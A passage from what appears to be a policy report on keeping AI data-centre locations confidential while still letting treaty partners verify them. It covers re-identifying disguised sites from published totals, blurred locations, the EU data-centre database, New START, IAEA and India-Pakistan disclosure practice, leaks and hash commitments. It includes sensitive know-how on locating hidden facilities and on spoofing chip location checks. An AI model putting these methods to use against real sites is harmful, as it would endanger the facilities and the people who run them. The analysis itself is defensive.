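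Counting the sites in a group is not enough to judge how well aggregation hides each one if outsiders already know about some of them. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) discusses a similar weakness in methods that hide a phone user's position among several decoys. The decoys help only if they all look equally likely to the attacker. Likewise, a combined capacity figure for four data centres does little to hide the fourth's capacity if the other three publish theirs.

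### Working out what the hidden sites hold

Suppose Norland's Western Province reports a total of 112,000 H100-equivalents at four sites. One is a campus whose operator advertises 100,000, and the other three are disguised. Anyone can subtract and find that the disguised sites hold 12,000 H100-equivalents between them.

A year later the province reports 120,000 chips at five sites. If the older sites haven't changed, the new one holds 8,000. An attacker who also finds a planning permit for the only large hall finished that year then knows the new site's chip count and address. This is called re-identification, which means identifying an individual site by combining aggregated or blurred data with other sources.

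Publishing exact totals every year is more dangerous than publishing one once, because an attacker can compare them. If the attacker had to estimate the campus's size from photographs and could be wrong by 10% either way, a single total would show only that the disguised sites might hold anything from 2,000 to 22,000 chips. But the campus is in both years' totals, so any error about its size cancels out when the attacker subtracts one total from the other.

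Many statistical offices also have a dominance rule, under which they withhold a total if one contributor makes up more than a set share of it. With a limit of 75%, Norland would withhold the Western Province's figure. But statisticians devised such rules to protect the large contributor, which in this case is already public. If there were four public campuses with 25,000 chips each, the largest would make up only 22% of the total. The rule would then let Norland publish the total, and anyone could still subtract the public campuses to find the other 12,000 chips. A register office would do better to subtract everything outsiders can already see and then apply its tests to the remainder.

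The office also has to stop readers from recovering the withheld figure. If Norland publishes a national total and a total for every other province, readers can find the missing 112,000 by subtraction. The office must then withhold a second province's total or combine the totals of two provinces.

### Coarser regions, rounding and delay

Say that the neighbouring Southern Province has 280,000 chips at public sites and 20,000 at disguised ones. An attacker who knows the capacity of every public site could work out the following:

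| What Norland publishes | Chips at the older disguised sites | Size of the new site |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total for each province | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Each total rounded to the nearest 10,000 | 5,000 to 15,000 | Under 20,000 |
| No total for the Western Province | Unknown | Unknown |
| One exact total for both provinces | 32,000 across the two | 8,000, if nothing else changed |
| Exact totals, three years late | 12,000, three years late | 8,000, three years late |

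Merging the provinces helps most when other sites are changing too. If a southern campus adds 15,000 chips in the same year, the joint total rises by 23,000, and the attacker has to know about the expansion to isolate the new site. The attacker's errors also matter more in a bigger region. A 10% error in counting 380,000 public chips is 38,000 chips, more than all the disguised sites hold.

Rounding hides a site only if the rounding unit is larger than the site. Rounding to the nearest 1,000 would hide nothing here, because the totals are already multiples of 1,000. Rounding to the nearest 50,000 would give 100,000 in both years and hide the new site, but a treaty partner could not see growth of that size either.

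Another option is to add random noise to the total. Differential privacy, the best-known standard for this, requires that changing one individual's data barely affect the published result. Andrés and colleagues explain that it suits statistics that no individual affects much. It suits a chip total poorly, because a single campus can make up most of the total. The noise needed to hide a campus of 100,000 chips would make a total of 112,000 useless. An office that wanted to protect only the disguised sites could add much less noise, but the noise would still have to be about as large as the number of chips at the largest disguised site.

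Delaying publication protects information that goes out of date, such as troop movements, but a data centre will probably still be at the same address in three years. Delay does make it harder to connect a rise in the number of chips with a building that has just opened. Publishing less often may help more, because a single report covering three openings of 8,000, 5,000 and 11,000 chips would show only the total rise of 24,000. But long delays would seriously weaken a treaty, since a partner who learns of new capacity three years late can't respond to a training run that took a few months.

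### Deliberately blurred positions

A register could instead publish a slightly inaccurate map location for each site. Andrés and colleagues devised a way to do this for phone users who want to find a nearby restaurant without revealing exactly where they are. They call the privacy guarantee geo-indistinguishability.

Take two possible locations for a site, x and x′. The guarantee limits how much more likely a published point can be if the site is at x than if it is at x′:

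chance of the point if the site is at x ≤ e^(ε × distance from x to x′) × chance of the point if the site is at x′

A smaller ε means more blur and stronger protection. With ε = 0.1 per kilometre, the probability of publishing a given point differs by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.6, between two true locations 5 km apart. The published point is therefore weak evidence for choosing between them. For two locations 50 km apart, the limit is e^5, or about 148, so the point may distinguish them almost perfectly. This is intentional, because readers should be able to tell one part of the country from another.

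A law that gave a value for ε without its unit would not define a level of protection, because an ε of 0.1 per metre would be a thousand times weaker than 0.1 per kilometre.

To meet the guarantee, the office draws the published point from a planar Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially with distance from the true site:

density = (ε² / 2π) × e^(−ε × distance)

The mechanism moves each point in a random direction, by a distance drawn from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1/ε. The mean distance is 2/ε, which is 20 km at ε = 0.1 per kilometre. At that setting, about 9% of points land within 5 km of the true site and another 9% land more than 40 km away.

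Even displacing a facility's reported location by 20 km hides little if only one building in the area could be the site. Andrés and colleagues give the example of an attacker who knows that somebody is at an airport but not which one. Any position accurate enough to find a nearby restaurant reveals the city, and therefore the airport.

The equivalent for a data centre is a map of buildings with enough power and cooling. Suppose the map shows only two candidates, and the published point is 10 km from one and 60 km from the other. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, the nearer one is now about 148 times as likely as the other, so the attacker can be more than 99% sure that it is the right site. If thirty suitable buildings stand within 5 km of one another in a large city, the same blur leaves the attacker with thirty candidates. Blurring therefore works best for small sites in built-up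 areas and does almost nothing for a campus in open country.

The office should also blur each site only once and publish the same point every year, since repeating it reveals nothing new. Drawing a new point each year weakens the guarantee in proportion to the number of releases. After ten years, an ε of 0.1 has become 1, and an attacker who averages the ten points gets an estimate that is on average about 7 km from the site, compared with 20 km for a single point.

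### The European Union's data-centre database

The EU already runs a register in which officials see individual sites and the public sees totals. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts, enough for roughly 400 H100s. The purpose is to track energy use and sustainability, so operators don't have to count AI chips. Every year they report:

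- the site's name, owner, operator and type
- its location, by the code for the municipality or similar local unit
- floor area, installed computing power and the level of backup for power and cooling
- electricity and water use
- server and storage capacity
- network bandwidth and data traffic.

Norland's register gives a site's location to the town level at most. Adding the site's name makes the location much more exact, because a name and a town are often enough to find the address.

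The public sees figures only for each member state and for the EU as a whole. These include the number of reporting sites, how many fall into each size category, and their total computing power, electricity use and water use. The largest category starts at 10 megawatts, so a site with about 10,000 H100s falls into the same category as a campus ten times its size.

The Commission also publishes average efficiency ratios by type and size of data centre, but only for groups of at least three data centres. The regulation sets no such minimum for the national totals. If a small country had only one reporting data centre, the national total for data centre electricity use would be that site's own figure.

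The rule of three is also weaker than it looks, because the averages give more weight to sites that use more energy. Suppose one site uses 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year and has a power usage effectiveness (total energy divided by the energy for computing) of 1.1, while two others each use 50 gigawatt-hours and have a ratio of 1.6. The weighted average is about 1.15, close to the large site's ratio, whereas a simple average would be 1.43. An efficiency ratio is not much use to a saboteur, but a chip register that copied this design for more sensitive figures would also need a dominance rule.

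### The dispute over confidentiality

Each government can see the entries for its own territory, and the Commission can see them all. Both must keep them confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the confidentiality requirement to early 2024, when Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, proposed identical wording. The Commission adopted it almost word for word.

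As part of the industry's case, DIGITALEUROPE (2024) argued that figures for electricity use and data traffic could show attackers which sites were strategically important. The regulation instead treats every individual entry as commercially confidential, including entries for sites of no interest to attackers.

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could break EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Sources close to the matter said the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site.

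Operators must also publish some information themselves, excluding trade secrets, but many don't. TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* reports that in late 2025 only 44 of the 186 Dutch data centres above 500 kilowatts had public electricity figures.

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a label for each site, with separate grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. According to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026), the first labels are due from 15 August 2027, and sites used solely for defence or civil protection are exempt. As of early November, the European Parliament and the Council could still reject the proposal but not amend it. An early draft, the Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), would have put each site's name, operator and location on its label.

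A label like that would reveal where a site is but not how big it is, because an efficient site can use one megawatt or five hundred. This suits an operator who worries about attackers comparing targets, but it is much less useful to residents who want to know how much water the site takes. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, makes that objection in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) and has asked the committee to rule on the secrecy. On 10 November, Nicolás González Casares, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, called for consumption figures for every site (Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*).

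The defence exemption can also help an attacker identify military sites. If a register lists every large civilian site by name, a large data centre that is missing from it is more likely to be military. An attacker could look for such gaps by comparing the register with satellite images. A government that wants to avoid this has to leave out some civilian sites as well, or stop publishing the names.

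### American pipeline maps

The US National Pipeline Mapping System gives the public and officials different views of the same records. The federal pipeline safety agency runs the system, which covers the main pipelines for natural gas and hazardous liquids. The agency closed it to the public after the September 2001 attacks and later reopened a limited version.

Anyone can now look up the pipelines in a county, but the public viewer shows only one county at a time. It stops zooming in at a scale of 1:24,000, where a centimetre on the map is 240 metres on the ground. The public can't download the underlying data. Government officials can apply for a more detailed view of the area they are responsible for, and pipeline companies can see their own lines.

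The public view is fairly precise, since the agency asks operators for positions accurate to within 500 feet, or about 150 metres. For a data centre, that would be nearly as good as an address. That precision is tolerable for pipelines because people who live beside one need to know about it, and operators already put up markers along the route.

The limits do more to stop someone from collecting the whole network than to hide any one pipe, though a patient person could still go through the country's roughly 3,000 counties one by one. A similar viewer for AI data centres would slow an attacker who wanted to compare every large campus, but it would expose a disguised site to the first person who opened the right county. The access given to officials is easier to copy. A fire chief in Hafby could see the halls there without getting a list of every site in Norland.

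### How signal delay locates a chip

Governments can also collect coarse locations in the first place, so that there is no exact address to leak. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, recommends timing a chip's replies to messages over the internet:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, so that another machine can't reply in its place.
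3. The server measures how long the exchange took.
4. Several servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere that fits all their measurements.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the round trip between a server and a chip takes one millisecond, the chip can be at most about 100 km from the server. Smugglers can delay the response to make the chip look more distant, but they can't make a chip in Shanghai respond to a server in Singapore within one millisecond.

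Real networks are slower than this limit because cables bend and equipment adds delay. IAPS puts the accuracy at about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. Methods that assume typical internet delays give a tighter estimate, but a well-funded cheat can use a fast private cable to make the chip look closer than it is. GPS is accurate to within metres but depends on the chip to report its own position, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake the signal.

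For export controls, it is often enough to locate a chip to within a few hundred kilometres. A check from a nearby server can show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in China without revealing which building it is in. The method works less well near a border. IAPS estimates that a system for catching smugglers would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and could use software alone.

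The results still need protection. A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,000 square kilometres, but one with a radius of 10 km covers only 314 and may contain only one large data centre. The attacker can use the map of candidate buildings as well with these circles as with blurred points. Chips in the same hall will also give very similar delays, so somebody with all the measurements could pick out a cluster of 40,000 chips without knowing its address.

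Timing can't locate chips that never respond. IAPS suggests combining it with a central register of chips, so that officials know which ones should respond and can investigate those that don't.

### Why a total can't be verified by itself

Now suppose Norland is cheating. The Western Province holds 142,000 chips, but the government still reports 112,000, leaving out a hall with 30,000. A foreign analyst can see the campus with 100,000 chips but can't tell whether the other sites hold 12,000 or 42,000.

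Outside evidence would expose a lie only if it involved more than 30,000 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that many chips need about 42 megawatts, or 2% of demand in a province that uses 2,000 megawatts. A steelworks or a cold winter could easily account for a difference that size.

Declaring only a total also makes cheating easier to deny. If a satellite finds an unfamiliar data hall, Norland can say the total already included the hall's chips. Had Norland declared a list of sites, an unlisted hall would itself break the agreement, and nobody would need to count chips to prove it.

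Inspectors can also check a random sample of sites if they have an entry for each one, but they can't choose sites to visit from a total alone. Suppose Norland declares 40 sites and gives false numbers for four of them. Inspectors who choose five at random have a 43% chance of visiting at least one site with a false entry, and with ten visits the chance rises to 70%.

The EU's database has this problem even without any suggestion of deliberate concealment. Schmidt and Joyner report that only about 770 data centres, 36% of those that should have reported, had done so by April 2026, and that the Commission considered 80% of the data accurate and reliable. The published totals therefore leave out most of the sites they are supposed to cover. Readers can see how many sites reported but not which ones, so a resident who knows of a large data centre nearby can't tell whether the national figure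 includes it.

Officials see the individual entries, so they can check who is missing, but they can't tell from an entry alone whether it is accurate. According to Legal 500, auditing the reported data is only something a later review of the labelling scheme may consider. A government can publish a vague total and still have it verified, but only if someone the other side trusts can read the underlying entries and check some of them on site. American and Russian inspectors did this for the public totals under the New START nuclear treaty.

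## How does disclosure to trusted parties work, and how does it fail?

Under restricted sharing, a government publishes only totals but gives the individual entries to named parties who accept duties of confidentiality. The risk depends heavily on who those parties are, because they differ in what they could do with a facility's address and in the consequences they would face for leaking it.

### Four kinds of recipient

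| Recipient | What it could verify | What it could misuse | What holds it to its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | Operators' declarations, by demanding records and visiting sites | Entries that officials leak or use to favour a company | Criminal law, the courts and the legislature |
| Ally | Whether exported chips are still where the buyer declared them | Commercial secrets, and entries it passes to other countries | Written agreements and its wish to keep receiving information |
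| International secretariat | Every member's declarations, with its own inspectors | Entries that staff pass to their home governments | Staff rules and each state's right to reject inspectors |
| Rival in a treaty | The other side's compliance, without relying on anyone else | The whole list, for spying or an attack | The value of the deal and the threat of retaliation |

A government can punish its own regulator's staff more easily than it can punish other trusted parties, but other countries give the regulator's findings little weight. If Norland's regulator confirms that Norland has declared all its data centres, Estmark is still relying on Norland's own claim.

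The usual response to an ally that leaks information is to stop sharing with it. British police stopped sharing information with American agencies in May 2017, after details of their investigation into the Manchester bombing appeared in the American press. They resumed about a day later, once they had received assurances. Stopping worked because the American agencies wanted further evidence. An ally needs a data centre's address only once, so it has less to lose by leaking it.

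A secretariat can convince more governments with its findings because no single party controls it. But its staff usually have legal immunity for their official work, so a state may be unable to prosecute them for leaking its secrets. Rivals most need convincing, but they are also the hardest recipients to stop from misusing the information.

Two countries can inspect each other, but dozens would struggle to arrange it. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. The parties' own inspectors carried out inspections in 95% of the bilateral cases, and institutional inspectors did so in 47% of the multilateral ones. Under an agreement between Washington and Beijing alone, each side would therefore probably give its list of facilities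 directly to the other.

### Site data under New START

The New START treaty, in force from February 2011 to February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes an extensive database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons it covered. The two governments exchanged data about every six months and notified each other of changes in between. Inspectors visited bases to check the data.

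The treaty, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), had different release rules for different kinds of data:

| Information | Who could make it public |
|---|---|
| Total numbers of deployed warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Either government |
| A government's other data on its own forces | That government |
| Other data obtained through the treaty | Either government, once both had agreed |
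| Coordinates, site diagrams and identifiers of individual weapons | Neither, unless both agreed |

The ban on releasing coordinates has no exception for a government's own sites, so Russia could apparently object if the United States wanted to publish the exact positions of American missile silos.

At first the United States released less than New START allowed. An American official says in the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* that all the exchanges are classified and only very general numbers might become public. Reif and Estanislau (2011), in *The Importance of Nuclear Transparency*, objected that the United States was free to publish detailed information about its own forces. Under the earlier START treaty, the two countries had published totals twice a year and the United States had released fuller documents on request, which let outsiders monitor compliance.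 Even Reif and Estanislau accepted that the exact locations of silos should stay secret. The State Department later published totals for both countries.

The exchange under New START broke down well before the treaty ended. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 and said that the United States would have to end its support for Ukraine before Russia returned. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then did the same, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on either arsenal and no negotiations under way to replace them (Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026)).

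Each government kept what it had already learned. Silo locations remain useful after warhead counts from 2022 go out of date, because silos don't move. The treaty's article on data does not require either government to return or destroy the data it received, and its release rules cover publication but do not mention private disclosure to an ally. Estmark would likewise keep the addresses of Norland's data centres if an AI agreement collapsed.

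New START is nevertheless good evidence that rivals can share a detailed list for years, at least of sites that satellites can already see.

### How the International Atomic Energy Agency handles secrets

The IAEA receives declarations from most of the world's governments. Its standard agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies also reprints, limits both what the agency may ask for and what it may do with the answers:

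- The agency must ask for no more information than it needs.
- It may give specific information only to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work.
- The board may publish a summary of a country's nuclear material if the countries directly concerned agree.
- A state may keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises, where inspectors can examine them again whenever they need to.
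- A state may reject a proposed inspector, though the board can step in if repeated refusals obstruct inspections.

Most of these rules would suit a register of AI facilities. For example, a state could show inspectors a data hall's floor plan in a reading room without letting the secretariat keep a copy, so anyone who stole the secretariat's files would get no floor plans.

The exception for the board is a serious weakness. The board consists of 35 governments, so information that reaches it may also reach a country's rivals. Reporters regularly obtain the agency's restricted reports on Iran soon after board members receive them. An AI secretariat could reduce this risk by telling its governing council only whether a site had passed inspection, but a council asked to punish a violation would want to see the evidence.

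The agency also limits what inspectors see on site. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, a state can ask for managed access, in which the state and the agency agree on restrictions to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help someone build a weapon. The restrictions must still allow the agency to credibly establish that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

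The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. In a data centre, the operator could screen off the network equipment while inspectors counted chips in the racks. Managed access can protect a building's contents, but it can't hide the location from inspectors because it begins after they arrive.

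### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan use disclosure for a different purpose, to let each other's armed forces know what they must not hit. In a 1988 agreement, described in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, each country promised not to attack the other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, they exchange lists of the installations' latitudes and longitudes.

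Both governments had reason to fear such an attack. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Pakistan worried that India might do the same to its own plants. India worried about Pakistan's new American F-16 fighter jets, according to *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024).

India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear installations despite armed conflict. Diplomats handed over the 35th consecutive set on 1 January 2026 (News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026)), less than a year after four days of fighting between the two countries. They exchange the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, so neither government has to go first.

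The lists of nuclear sites that India and Pakistan exchange may reveal less than their agreement suggests. Mehmood (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, found that the 1999 lists, the only public ones, gave coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds. Rounding to the nearest minute leaves an error of about a kilometre. The point may also represent an area rather than a building, and Mehmood estimates that the site lies within 3 to 6 km of it, which leaves an area of up to 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive installations, he says, the two countries give the coordinates of a nearby town instead.

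Mehmood thinks this makes the lists useless for targeting. That seems too strong, because a circle of that size may contain only one site that looks like a nuclear plant, and anyone can buy satellite images of it. Blurred locations for data centres have the same weakness.

The lists may also be incomplete. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* describes a duty to list all nuclear-related facilities, but Mehmood thinks each government is allowed to leave out sites it wants to keep secret. The agreement refers to each country's "nuclear installations and facilities" without any exception, which fits NTI's reading better. But it has no inspections or penalties, so either government can omit sites in practice. Both governments have questioned whether the other's list is complete.

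The ban on attacks covers any nuclear installation, listed or not, so a government that leaves a site off its list keeps the legal protection. But the omission makes it easier for the other side to claim that it hit the site by mistake.

It is hard to tell how much the agreement's lists have done to prevent attacks. Mehmood, writing before the fighting of 2025, found no verified attack or plan for one since 1988. He suggests that both armed forces treat the listed coordinates as off limits and have been able to spend less on air defence around the sites, but he acknowledges that war plans are secret. Both countries have nuclear weapons and could retaliate, and critics such as the nuclear-policy analyst Toby Dalton think this deterrence explains the restraint.

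Governments would have less reason to make or keep a similar pledge for data centres. Bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material over a wide area, but destroying a data centre would cause no comparable disaster. Some governments might also see disabling a rival's best data centres as a way to protect themselves, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. Still, a pledge would give a government something in return for its list of sites. Iran declared its enrichment plants to the IAEA without any comparable promise from the countries that later bombed them.

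India and Pakistan also need much less from their lists than the parties to an AI treaty would. Neither country uses the lists to verify a limit, so approximate positions are enough.

### The American list that officials published by accident

On 7 May 2009 the US Government Printing Office put a 266-page list of civilian nuclear sites and activities on its website. It was the draft of the first American declaration to the IAEA under the Additional Protocol, and it covered hundreds of facilities, with 14 diagrams of buildings or sites. Nobody had stolen it. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), an investigation by the auditors who work for Congress, reconstructed how it got there:

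1. The agencies that compiled the list marked it "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", an IAEA label with no legal force in the United States.
2. The State Department's letter to the White House called it "Sensitive but Unclassified", a label that many federal offices didn't use.
3. White House clerks delivered it to Congress without explaining how to handle it.
4. The House Parliamentarian read the president's one-page message but not the list, and ordered the whole document printed because it was unclassified.
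5. A House clerk had doubts, locked it in a safe and consulted four other offices. She then sent it to the printers.
6. Staff at the printing office checked the page numbers and format.

The Federation of American Scientists found the list on 1 June and posted its own copy. Copies were still on several websites in October. The printing office had also produced more than 900 paper copies, and by December it had about 670 of them in a safe.

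Officials from the Energy and Commerce departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. Most of the information was already public. Congress had also barred the agencies from including anything classified or of direct national security significance, and they had reviewed the list several times to check for such information. After the release, the Energy Department asked its laboratories to check their security but did not increase it anywhere.

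The same officials said that collecting the information in one document had made it sensitive. They worried about malicious readers, and about foreign governments that might look for omissions and press the IAEA to inspect American sites more rigorously. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO* criticised the auditors for endorsing the "sensitive" label after finding no harm.

That criticism is partly right, but a lack of visible damage after a few months is weak evidence that a list is harmless. The agencies did not formally assess the effect of the release, and they had an interest in playing it down. Their better argument is that they had removed the dangerous details beforehand. Doing the same in an AI treaty would be less reassuring, because the most sensitive sites are also the ones a rival would most want to check.

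GAO asked the agencies to agree on common rules for marking and handling such documents, but later closed the recommendation because the agencies never completed an agreement. The State Department did change its cover letter to Congress, adding a plain instruction not to print the documents or post them on a website. An AI register shared by several agencies would need an equally plain instruction, preferably on every page.

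### The theft of American personnel records

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handled background checks for much of the federal government, discovered that intruders had copied personnel records for about 4.2 million current and former employees. They had also copied background checks on 21.5 million people, including applicants for security clearances and some of their partners. The background check forms asked about debts, relatives, foreign contacts and mental health. American officials suspected China, which denied responsibility.

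Together, the forms gave a foreign intelligence service a way to look for people it could recruit or blackmail, which made them worth an effort that no single form would have justified. A central register of AI facilities would similarly be worth far more effort to attack than one company's records, because a single successful break-in could reveal every site.

The files may also have exposed people who were not in them. The CIA kept its own clearance records, so a supposed diplomat missing from the State Department's records might be an intelligence officer. That September, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had withdrawn officers from Beijing as a precaution. A stolen register of civilian data centres could similarly help a spy identify military ones, because they would be missing from it.

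The intruders took the background files in 2014. OPM did not detect the intrusion until April 2015, and discovered the theft of those files only later, during its investigation. Such delays make secret theft harder to respond to than accidental publication. An operator that sees its address online can hire guards the same day, but it has no reason to act if it doesn't know that a foreign intelligence service has the address.

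OPM had some warning, since its inspector general recommended in November 2014 that it consider shutting down computer systems that lacked a valid security authorisation. A Homeland Security official told Congress that encryption would not have protected the files, because the intruders had valid login details and the system would have decrypted the data for them.

### Insiders and onward sharing

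A trusted reader can leak entries without any help from hackers, and the chance of this rises with the number of readers and with time. As an invented example, suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the register or losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1% a year with 10 readers and 39% with 500. Even with 10 readers, the chance reaches about 10% over a decade, and a data centre may operate for longer than that.

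People who have left their jobs still count as readers of disclosed information, since they may remember it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect staff turnover to be a problem for an AI inspectorate. They put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 or more. Inspectors might therefore leave to work for the companies whose sites they had visited.

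Recipients can also deliberately pass on what they are told. In May 2017 President Trump shared intelligence on the Islamic State, reportedly from Israel, with Russia's foreign minister and ambassador, and defended this as his right. An ally's promise of confidentiality may restrain its officials more than its leader, who can decide that sharing serves the national interest.

International inspectors may have divided loyalties too, as when the CIA infiltrated weapons inspection teams in Iraq. A government can object to individual inspectors, but it may not know which ones report to an intelligence service.

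### What can access rules prevent?

Need-to-know access means that people see only the entries their work requires. Suppose Norland has 40 sites and 10 inspectors. If each inspector can read only four entries instead of the whole register, a leak is just as likely but exposes four sites instead of 40. The weak point is the staff who maintain the computer system, because they can often read files they have no reason to open. Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large collection of secret US National Security Agency documents in 2013, was a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator.

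Splitting the records between two offices reduces the damage from a break-in. One office could hold a code and chip count for each site, while the other held the list that matched codes to addresses. A thief would have to steal both. But if the offices use the same network or the same administrator, one intrusion may be enough to get both.

Norland could even keep the second list itself. Estmark's inspectors would choose a code at random, and Norland would reveal the address shortly before the visit. If they visited five sites a year, they would learn five addresses in the first year instead of 40. This has two costs:

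- Estmark couldn't use satellites to watch sites whose addresses it didn't have.
- Norland might wait to see which code the inspectors chose and then send them to whichever building was in order, unless it had fixed the addresses beforehand with a cryptographic commitment.

The protection would also wear off. If the inspectors never repeated a visit, they would know all 40 addresses after eight years.

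A log records who opened which entry and when. It can deter a curious employee and help investigators after a leak. An automatic alert can stop somebody who opens 40 entries when the job requires four. But a spy who uses a stolen password appears in the log as the employee it belongs to. Someone also has to read the log, and that person should not be an administrator who could alter it.

Letting inspectors view documents without copying them works best when the documents are long or complicated. An inspector who studies a wiring diagram for an hour in a guarded room will forget most of it, but can remember "12 Mill Lane, Hafby" for life. These safeguards can therefore protect a whole register much better than one important address.

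### Confidentiality in proposals for AI treaties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty borrows from both the IAEA and New START. Under *Article X*, the new agency would have to take precautions to protect commercial, security and state secrets. Inspectors would report to its executive council only what was relevant to the treaty. A challenge inspection would need a majority vote of the council, after which the inspected state would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Both that state and the one that requested the inspection would have to approve the team, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

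The article protects whistleblowers more firmly than sites. Revealing a whistleblower's identity without authority would violate the treaty, but the article attaches no such consequence to leaking a facility's location. Whistleblowers could also take credible evidence of an undeclared data centre directly to another government instead of the agency. That would make cheating riskier, since a rival could act even if the agency were slow. But an employee who wrongly believed that a secret site was illegal could give its address to the government most likely to attack it.

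A leak clause would be easy to add but hard to enforce. If an address reached a foreign intelligence service, the victim would have to prove that it came from the register rather than from satellite imagery or a neighbour. Daley proposes letting the inspected state check exactly what the other side collected. This would help establish what inspectors knew, but not whom they told.

### Treaties that protect outside observation

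Governments need to share less if each can monitor the others with its own satellites and other national technical means. New START barred each side from interfering with the other's systems or hiding weapons from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten non-interference clauses and seven bans on concealment in their dataset, all in bilateral treaties. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty that left national technical means unobstructed would be new and useful.

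The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would extend both rules to every party, which would be unusual but not entirely new. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had 22 original parties and contained both. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests also forbids interference, though it has never entered into force.

A ban on concealment could rule out disguised data centres. New START prohibited only concealment that impeded verification. It exempted cover and concealment practices at bases for land-based missiles, and shelters that protect weapons from the weather. The institute's draft has similar wording but no exemption for secure sites. A government could argue that an unmarked building doesn't impede verification as long as inspectors have its address. Its rival might reply that satellites can't monitor a building that looks like a warehouse. Negotiators would have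 to settle this in the text, because a strict ban would make governments give up the disguise that restricted sharing is supposed to preserve.

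## Can a government commit to a list of locations without revealing it?

A government can publish a short number that commits it to its whole list of locations without revealing any of them. It can then reveal one entry at a time, and anyone who has the number can check that the entry hasn't changed. A rival starts with no addresses under this method, whereas restricted sharing gives it addresses that it could leak or use to attack the sites. The number doesn't prove that the list is complete or true, so inspectors still have to visit the sites.

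### Hash functions and commitments

A hash function is a public calculation that turns any text into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter changes the whole result. Two properties make hashes useful for secret lists:

- Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the text, as long as the text is hard to guess.
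- Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

To commit to a statement, Norland hashes it and gives Estmark the hash. When Norland later reveals the statement, Estmark hashes it and compares the two hashes. Norland can't substitute a different statement, because it would need one with the same hash.

If a government hashes a location on its own, others can easily find it by guessing. Suppose Norland is divided into 10 million numbered one-kilometre squares. If Norland hashed only the number of a site's square, Estmark could hash all 10 million numbers and look for a match, which would take a laptop seconds. Including the site's chip count would barely help. If the count could be any whole number up to 100,000, there would be a trillion combinations, and a good graphics card could try them all in minutes.

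Norland can prevent this by adding a secret random number of 256 binary digits to the text before hashing it. Estmark would then have to try about 10^77 random numbers for every square. Norland reveals the random number only when it opens the entry.

### Joining many entries in a hash tree

Norland can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to reveal one entry at a time. If it committed to the whole list as one text, it would have to reveal everything at once.

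If Norland's list has four entries, A to D, it first hashes each one. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the pair, and does the same for C and D. Finally, it joins the two new hashes and hashes them to get a single number, the root, which it gives to Estmark.

To prove that C was on the list, Norland reveals C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Estmark can recalculate the root from these and compare it with the one it already has. It learns nothing about A, B or D, provided each contains its own secret random number.

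### The escrow proposed for North Korea

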